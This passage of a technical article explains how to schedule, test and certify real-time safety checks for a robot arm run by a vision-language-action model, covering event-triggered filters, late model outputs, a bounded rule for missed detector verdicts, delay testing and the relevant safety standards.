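The proof assumes the worst-case times are known. Blanco and colleagues measured how long each layer of four older image networks took on each accelerator. Nobody has dependable figures of this kind for a VLA model on a GPU.

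Under the heavier load, two of the competing schedulers met 51% of soft deadlines overall, but some clients had none of their requests finished on time. A scheduler that treats the arm's judge as one soft job among many might likewise never run it, and the overall average could hide this. Each soft check therefore needs its own minimum rate.

### Running a filter only when it is needed

Ogri and colleagues show how a filter can run less often without losing its proof of safety. They use a number $r$ that measures how close the current command is to breaking the safety condition, which holds when $r \le 0$. Suppose $r$ rises by at most $a$ per second while the command stays the same, and the filter takes at most $T$ seconds. If the software starts the filter at time $t_k$, while $r$ is no higher than $-aT$, then until the filter finishes

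$$r(t) \le -aT + a(t - t_k) \le 0.$$

The old command is therefore safe until the new one is ready. The machine will have moved by then, so the filter also gives the new command a safety margin, $\delta$.

Two counters determine when the filter starts. One rises as the current command gets close to the safety limit, and the other rises when that command differs too much from the one the controller requests. Both decay over time. The filter starts when either counter reaches its threshold, much as a nerve cell fires when it has built up enough charge.

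Ogri and colleagues simulated a spacecraft approaching a target from about 9 m away over 120 seconds, with $T$ set to 50 ms.

| Filter | Times it ran | Safety condition |
|---|---|---|
| Every 50 ms, ignoring its own delay | 2,401 | Briefly broken |
| Every 50 ms, allowing for the delay | 2,401 | Always held |
| Only when a counter reached its threshold | 142 | Always held |

The new method ran the filter 94% less often. Of the 142 runs, 138 started because the command had drifted from the one the controller requested, and four started for safety reasons. The filter that did not account for its delay violated the condition meant to keep the spacecraft safe, but the spacecraft never left the safe region.

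The proof assumes that the machine's motion follows linear equations with limited disturbances, that the software knows the machine's exact state, that the thrusters are strong enough to maintain the margin, and that the filter's running time has a known upper limit. In this example, $\delta$ had to be more than 0.0144 to cover the delay but less than 0.0163 for the thrusters to achieve it. With the other settings unchanged, no value of $\delta$ would work if the filter could take longer than about 57 ms. A filter that occasionally took twice its expected time would invalidate the proof.

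The software also has to keep updating the counters, which it did every 2.5 ms in the simulation. A simple check was therefore always running, and only the computationally heavy calculation was paused. The arm would probably save less computation than the spacecraft. Its model produces a new command every 50 ms, and the filter has to check each one unless the arm ignores it and keeps following the last approved command.

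Agarwal tested different intervals at which the software could update the object's position, to find a suitable one. The filter ran every period throughout, and the object moved at 5 cm/s.

| Periods between position updates | Collisions |
|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 22.8% to 24.8% |
| 40 | 28.4% |
| 80 | 30.0% |
| Never updated | 30.3% |

Updating once a second (every 20 periods) worked about as well as updating every 50 ms. But the object moved only 5 cm in that second, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers that distance in about 30 ms, so the arm's designer can repeat the experiment to choose an interval but can't reuse the one-second figure.

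### When the model itself is late

The arm also needs something to do while it waits for the model. If the model returns action chunks, the arm can continue with actions from the last chunk, much as D3 lets a car continue with its previous plan. These actions need an expiry time because the image they are based on keeps getting older.

Consider the slower model that takes 200 ms and returns eight actions, and suppose the software starts each call as soon as the previous one ends. If a hazard appears just after the camera takes the image for one call, the model can't respond until the next call has finished. If the two calls take $L_k$ and $L_{k+1}$, the arm is safe from that hazard only if

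$$L_k + L_{k+1} \le T_{check}.$$

At 0.5 m/s, a hand 0.30 m away leaves 500 ms for detection and decision. The software should therefore discard any action that would still be running more than 500 ms after the image it was based on. The arm keeps moving if two consecutive calls take the normal total of 400 ms, or if one takes 300 ms and the next takes 200 ms. If both take 300 ms each, the old actions expire and the arm brakes. Without an expiry time, the arm would continue on old actions until the new chunk arrived.

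At 1.0 m/s only 200 ms is available, so this model is always too slow to protect the hand by itself. The arm can use the model's action chunks at that speed only if a fast filter checks each action against the hand's current position just before the arm carries it out.

Real-time chunking, which the robotics company Physical Intelligence introduced in 2025, smooths the change from one chunk to the next. The software starts the next call while the arm is still moving and estimates how many actions the arm will carry out before the call ends. It fixes those actions and has the model fill in the rest to match, much as an image generator fills in a missing part of a picture. For a 200 ms call at 20 Hz, it would fix four actions.

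The method suits models such as π0.5 that refine a whole chunk at once, and it doesn't require retraining. But the fixed actions can't respond to a hand that appears after the call has started, so the filter still has to check them. If the call takes longer than the software estimated, the arm will already have carried out actions that the new chunk was free to change, and its movement may become jerky.

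Slowing down gives a late check more time and is less disruptive than braking to a stop. Suppose the arm is moving at 1.0 m/s towards a stationary hand 0.30 m away. Its detector runs on a second processor and may miss two checks in a row. When the third check also fails to arrive, the arm may have travelled 0.17 m since the last image with a verdict, which leaves 0.13 m. The next verdict is due in 50 ms and stopping takes 100 ms, so the arm can continue at

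$$\frac{0.13}{0.05 + 0.10} \approx 0.87 \text{ m/s}.$$

If that check is late too, the same calculation gives 0.58 m/s, and then 0.38 m/s. Each further miss reduces the speed by a third, so the arm slows smoothly instead of stopping abruptly. This makes the work slower, and the speeds would have to be lower for a moving hand.

When the delay lasts too long for any of these measures, the fallback controller takes over. It responds fastest if it is already running. In the pendulum experiment, the safe controller calculated a command every 4 ms even while the network was controlling the pendulum, so the software only had to choose which command to send. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can itself make a machine unstable, so the system should be slower to return control to the model than to take it away. The designer might require, for example, 20 on-time outputs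 in a row before the model takes over again.

### A decision procedure for the arm

1. Choose the default action and make sure nothing can delay it. On the arm, the watchdog triggers the brakes. A machine without a safe default needs a fallback controller before its designer goes any further.

2. Start each check as soon as its input is available. The arm's detector examines the camera image, so it doesn't need to wait for the model's command. On the second processor it takes up to 20 ms and finishes before the model does. This shortens an ordinary cycle from 46 ms to 38 ms and a slow one from 56 ms to 48 ms, which is within the deadline. The model can now take 42 ms instead of 34 ms, and the software hasn't skipped anything.

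3. Give the essential checks their own processor or their own reserved time. The command limits and the filter get a dedicated core of the main processor. The detector shares the second processor with the judge, so it gets the first 20 ms of every period. The judge gets the other 30 ms and takes 1.5 s per verdict instead of 0.9 s, which still meets its 2 s deadline. For this to work, the designer has to split the judge's work into pieces that fit into 30 ms.

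4. Decide what to drop if the work still doesn't fit. The judge goes first, and the arm slows to 0.5 m/s without it. The filter and the command limits never go. If the filter runs out of time or finds no solution, the arm brakes.

5. Decide what the arm does when the model is late. If each call returns at least three actions, the arm can use the spare ones, provided that the filter checks each one just before the arm carries it out. At 1.0 m/s, no action may still be running 200 ms after its image, which allows two spare actions. At 1.5 m/s the limit is 100 ms and allows none, so the arm brakes at the first late output.

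6. Run the arm and count how often it brakes. If that is acceptable, it doesn't need a skip rule. If it still brakes too often because the detector is late, the designer can consider letting it proceed without the detector's verdict for up to two periods in a row at 1.0 m/s, and for none at 1.5 m/s.

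## Testing a rule for skipping checks, and what the standards require

Suppose the arm still brakes too often because its detector of unfamiliar inputs is late, so the designer lets the arm proceed without the detector's result for up to two periods in a row. Nobody can test that decision until the designer has written down exactly what the arm may do and when.

### A written rule for the detector

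| Entry | Rule |
|---|---|
| Check | Detector of unfamiliar inputs, on the second processor |
| Deadline | A verdict within 50 ms of each image |
| Basis for the limit on misses | With a hand 0.30 m away, a closing speed of 0.9 m/s and a 100 ms stop, braking must start within 233 ms |
| Trigger | No verdict with the current image's time has arrived by the deadline |
| Permitted misses | Two in a row |
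| Action during a permitted miss | Carry out the command if the filter and the command limits have approved it |
| Default action | Brake at the third miss in a row, or at the first miss outside the conditions below |
| Conditions | A separate depth sensor shows nobody closer than 0.30 m and no closing speed above 0.9 m/s, and the command does not close the gripper |
| The rule lapses | After any change to the model, software, computer, power settings or cameras; if the arm reaches a third miss more than once an hour; in any case after six months |

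The speed limit is lower than the 1.0 m/s in the earlier calculation because that calculation assumed the detector's third run would succeed within 20 ms. A hazard that appears just after one image is first visible in the next, 50 ms later. The third image to show it comes 100 ms after that, and if the third run fails too, the watchdog triggers the brakes another 50 ms later. The total is 200 ms, which is all the time available at 1.0 m/s. At 0.9 m/s there are 33 ms to spare.

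The filter must also use the depth sensor to find people, so that a strange camera image can't mislead both the model and the filter.

The trigger is a late detector, not a slow model, because a slow model does the most harm when the camera view is unfamiliar.

### Making the verdicts late on purpose

To test the rule, an engineer needs a version of the detector that withholds its verdict on request. The engineer withholds one verdict, then two, three and ten in a row, at random moments in the arm's work. The arm should continue through two misses and start to brake within 50 ms of the third image. A separate instrument on the brake circuit should measure this time, because an overloaded computer may also record its own delays late. With 300 correct stops and no failures, the engineer can be 95% confident that the brakes fail to start on time in no more than about 1% of such cases.

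The engineer then repeats the test after crashing the detector, freezing the main processor, and making the detector return an old "safe" verdict. The arm should treat the old verdict as missing.

The delays should cover a wide range, because a robot may tolerate delay up to a threshold and then fail. *DynamicVLA* (2026) describes a model that normally takes about six control steps to return each batch of 20 actions. The success rate held steady with up to about four extra steps of delay. With more, the robot ran out of actions before the next batch arrived, and the success rate fell.

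Injected delays include only the patterns the engineer has thought of, and overloading the processor produces others. On the arm, the engineer can run extra copies of the judge on the second processor until the detector starts to miss its deadline, and then keep adding copies.

If robots share a server, the load also depends on the other robots. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for managing shared servers and reports how many robots it could serve while meeting 98% of deadlines. Even at that rate, a robot that calls its model twice a second could miss 144 deadlines an hour. When several models shared a GPU and served up to 18 robots, vLLM-Omni, a widely used alternative, missed every deadline. An overload test should therefore include every robot that might use the server, plus a few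 more.

### When delay looks harmless

A robot can pass a delay test because nothing in the test was moving. In *vla.cpp*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) present software that runs eleven VLA models on many kinds of computer. In one experiment, they added a delay between each call to a model controlling an ALOHA robot and the robot receiving its next actions, and ran ten episodes at each delay.

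| Added delay | Successes | Average actions per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 10 of 10 | 97.6 |
| 150 ms | 10 of 10 | 93.2 |
| 330 ms | 10 of 10 | 90.8 |
| 530 ms | 9 of 10 | 96.8 |
| 1,000 ms | 9 of 10 | 99.6 |
| 2,000 ms | 10 of 10 | 92.4 |

The robot stood still during the two-second delay, and so did almost everything around it, so the old image was still accurate when the robot moved again. The table therefore doesn't show that such a delay is harmless in general. The count of actions also leaves out the waiting, so it doesn't show that the work took longer. The samples are also small. With ten successes in ten episodes, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 72% to 100%.

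In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues used the model SmolVLA to control a UR10e robot arm as it moved a cup to a basket. They ran 20 episodes on each of four computers, and the time from request to answer ranged from 0.11 s to 3.65 s. The arm succeeded 15, 12, 12 and 14 times, from the fastest computer to the slowest. It picked up the cup and carried it to the basket in all 80 episodes, and all 27 failures happened when it released the cup. With so many failures at the same step, a pass-or-fail score could easily miss an effect of delay. The computers also differed in more than speed, since two used a network connection and one used a different numerical precision.

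Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the small samples and nearly static scenes, and call for tests with moving objects. Their results are good evidence that a robot can finish a job slowly when nothing is changing around it. But the experiments measured task success, not the risk to a person who reaches in, so they provide no evidence that a late safety check is harmless.

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested delays with moving objects in *VLALagBench*, running 200 episodes at each setting with a simulated robot controlled by π0.5. When the target was almost still, a 200 ms delay changed the success rate by only a few percentage points. When the robot had to place a bowl on a plate moving at 0.1 m/s, a 100 ms delay cut its success rate from 71.5% to 40.5%. A placement counted as a success only if the bowl landed within 3 cm of the plate's centre.

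The same pattern appeared on a real arm with delays of 267 to 467 ms. The arm succeeded in all five attempts at every setting when the target was still. When it had to pick up a small bag moving at 2 cm/s, successes fell from three in five at the shortest delay to none in five at the longest. Five attempts are too few to rely on alone, but the result agrees with the much larger simulation.

Task success can also rise without the robot reacting any faster. In one simulated task, π0.5 had to drop a package into a basket moving at 0.1 m/s, with a 200 ms delay. It succeeded in 48.5% of episodes when the arm paused during each model call, and in 81.5% when the arm kept moving on earlier actions. Both methods based their actions on images of the same average age. With the second method, however, a worker who reaches in during a call meets a moving arm instead of a still one.

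### Simulators that wait

Many simulators stop the simulated world while the model computes, so a check that takes ten seconds does no more harm than one that takes ten milliseconds. *Reflex* (2026) reports that existing simulation benchmarks generally work this way. Tabbara and colleagues tested their safety filter in one of these simulators.

*Homeward* (2026) gives an idea of how much delay can matter when such a simulator leaves it out. The paper presents an addition to robot models that takes 0.21 s per call. This caused no delay in the main experiments because the simulator waited. A further test added a delay of 0.25 s. When the robot held still during each call, its success rate with the addition changed little, by between −3.7 and +1.2 percentage points. When the robot acted on images that were 0.25 s old, its success rate fell by 15 to 48 points without the addition and by 38 to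 70 points with it.

A simulator can pause while the model computes and still reproduce the delay. The one in *Roboclock* (2026) saves the scene, pauses, and measures how long the computation takes. It then restores the scene and runs it forward for that time under the old commands before the new ones take effect. The arm's designer could use the same method with running times recorded on the arm. Replaying them in their original order would preserve the bursts, which a constant delay leaves out.

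### A late check and a hazard together

The most important test of the detector's rule combines a missing verdict with the danger the detector guards against. The engineer puts a dummy hand 0.30 m from the arm, shows the camera an unfamiliar scene, and withholds three of the detector's verdicts while the arm approaches the hand at 0.9 m/s. The engineer also has to make the filter approve the commands, because the filter would normally stop the arm and the test could then succeed even if the skip rule were wrong.

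The engineer should run the test with the delay alone, the hazard alone and both together. In each run, the engineer should record the distance between the hand and the arm when the arm stops, or the force of contact if they touch. Whether the arm finished its task is irrelevant to this test.

The hazard should appear just after the camera has taken an image, which is the worst moment. If the engineer chooses the moment at random, only one trial in ten will fall within the 5 ms after an image, so a test with ten trials may miss the worst case.

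### Records in service

Once the arm is in use, the control program, not the detector, should record every missing verdict. Each entry should include the time of the image, the number of misses in a row, the arm's speed, the distance to the nearest person, and the version of every model and program involved. The log then shows how often the arm skips the check, how many checks it skips in a row, and how often somebody is nearby during a skip.

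The designer can also learn what the skipped checks would have shown by having the arm save the image from each skipped period and running the detector on it later, when there is time. If the arm skips 1% of its checks, this adds 720 images and about six seconds of computing an hour. Suppose the detector would have raised an alarm on 5% of the skipped images but raises one on only 0.5% of the others. The arm is then more likely to skip a check when it needs one, and the designer should withdraw the rule even if nobody has been hurt.

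A software update can invalidate earlier tests by changing the timing or what the robot does. Wen and colleagues show the effect on timing with two programs that run π0.5 on the same GPU, an RTX 4090. The 99th-percentile time was 60.6 ms with one and 32.8 ms with the other. The robot's behavior changed when Nguyen and colleagues ran SmolVLA in their own software, because a small difference in numerical precision altered how the model located parts of the image. The error was large enough to reverse a gripper command, and correcting it raised success on one task from two episodes in ten to nine in ten.

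The arm can enforce part of the rule's last entry by itself. At start-up, the control program compares the installed versions and power settings with those listed in the rule. If anything differs, it permits no skips until someone repeats the tests.

### Aircraft: ASTM F3269

The standard most relevant to a skip rule is F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, from the international standards organisation ASTM. ASTM published it in November 2021 and lists it as active. It applies mainly to uncrewed aircraft with a function, such as a neural network, that was not developed to the usual aerospace standards. Its safety monitor and recovery function correspond to the monitor and the safe controller in the Simplex architecture.

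| ASTM requirement | Consequence for a skip rule |
|---|---|
| Quantify and address all delays from sensor input to completed recovery | Every permitted miss must be part of the total |
| The monitor evaluates behaviour "continuously" | The designer must justify any gap |
| Detect and handle failures of the monitor and other safety components | A missing verdict cannot pass unnoticed |
| The recovery function's output is available when the monitor selects it | The fallback controller must be ready before the switch |
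| Calculate data-quality attributes, such as latency, for the monitor's inputs | The software must track how old the data is |

ASTM sets no numerical limit on delay and doesn't define "continuously". An appendix gives an optional example of how to meet the timing requirement. The requirements don't cover inference time that varies, or a monitor that skips a run by design. A designer could argue that every digital monitor works at intervals, so a longer interval is acceptable if the total delay is still short enough. A certifier could reply that a skipped run is a component failure, which the designer must handle instead of permitting. The certifier's reading is safer, especially if the aircraft has no other check to rely on.

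A learned check can also be hard to certify. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped write this version of the standard, explain the reasoning behind it in *ASTM F3269*. The monitor needs the level of assurance that the function it protects would otherwise have needed. A filter based on a formula might reach that level, but a large neural network used as a monitor would have the same certification problem as the controller.

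### Road vehicles: ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800

The software part of ISO 26262 is ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), which ISO confirmed as current in 2024. ISO is drafting a third edition of the series. The listing for ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026) gives 14 October 2026 for the draft's voting stage, and UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecast publication in 2027.

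Besides the fault-tolerant time interval, ISO 26262 requires an upper estimate of the software's execution time. This estimate is hard to justify for a large model on a GPU. An annex covers freedom from interference between software elements, which a model would violate if it overran and took a check's processor time.

ISO limits the standard to hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour and excludes nominal performance, so it is important to write the deadline down. If a specification requires a check to return a result within 50 ms, a later result is plainly a malfunction. Without a specified deadline, a manufacturer might argue that a slow model is working normally.

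ISO also allows a company to depart from the standard's own requirements, such as those on how to develop and test software, if it gives a rationale and has it evaluated. This doesn't allow a car to skip a safety check on the road, but a rule for skipping checks deserves the same kind of written justification and review.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, extends this work to AI. ISO published the first edition in December 2024 as a Publicly Available Specification, which is less formal than a full international standard. The detailed contents list of the August 2024 draft has no heading on timing, latency or skipped checks, though timing may come up in an annex on the computer that will run the AI. The draft also has sections on collecting data from cars in use and on revalidating and reapproving a model after retraining, which is when a skip rule should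 lapse.

### Other machines: IEC 61508, ISO 10218 and UL 4600

IEC 61508, which ISO adapted into ISO 26262, has been in its second edition since 2010. Its process safety time gives a simple test for a skip rule, since each permitted miss lengthens the interval between checks. The detector's rule passes at 0.9 m/s but would fail at 1.0 m/s, where the arm might not stop until the moment of contact.

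ISO 10218, which covers industrial robots, is the most relevant of these standards to the arm. ISO published new editions of both parts in 2025. If the installation relies on keeping people at a safe distance, the designer must include the permitted misses in the arm's response time. At a closing speed of 2.0 m/s, each permitted miss adds 10 cm to that safe distance.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers autonomous products such as self-driving cars. It calls for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. A manufacturer that lets its machine skip a check would have to defend the rule in that argument, with the delay tests and service records as evidence.
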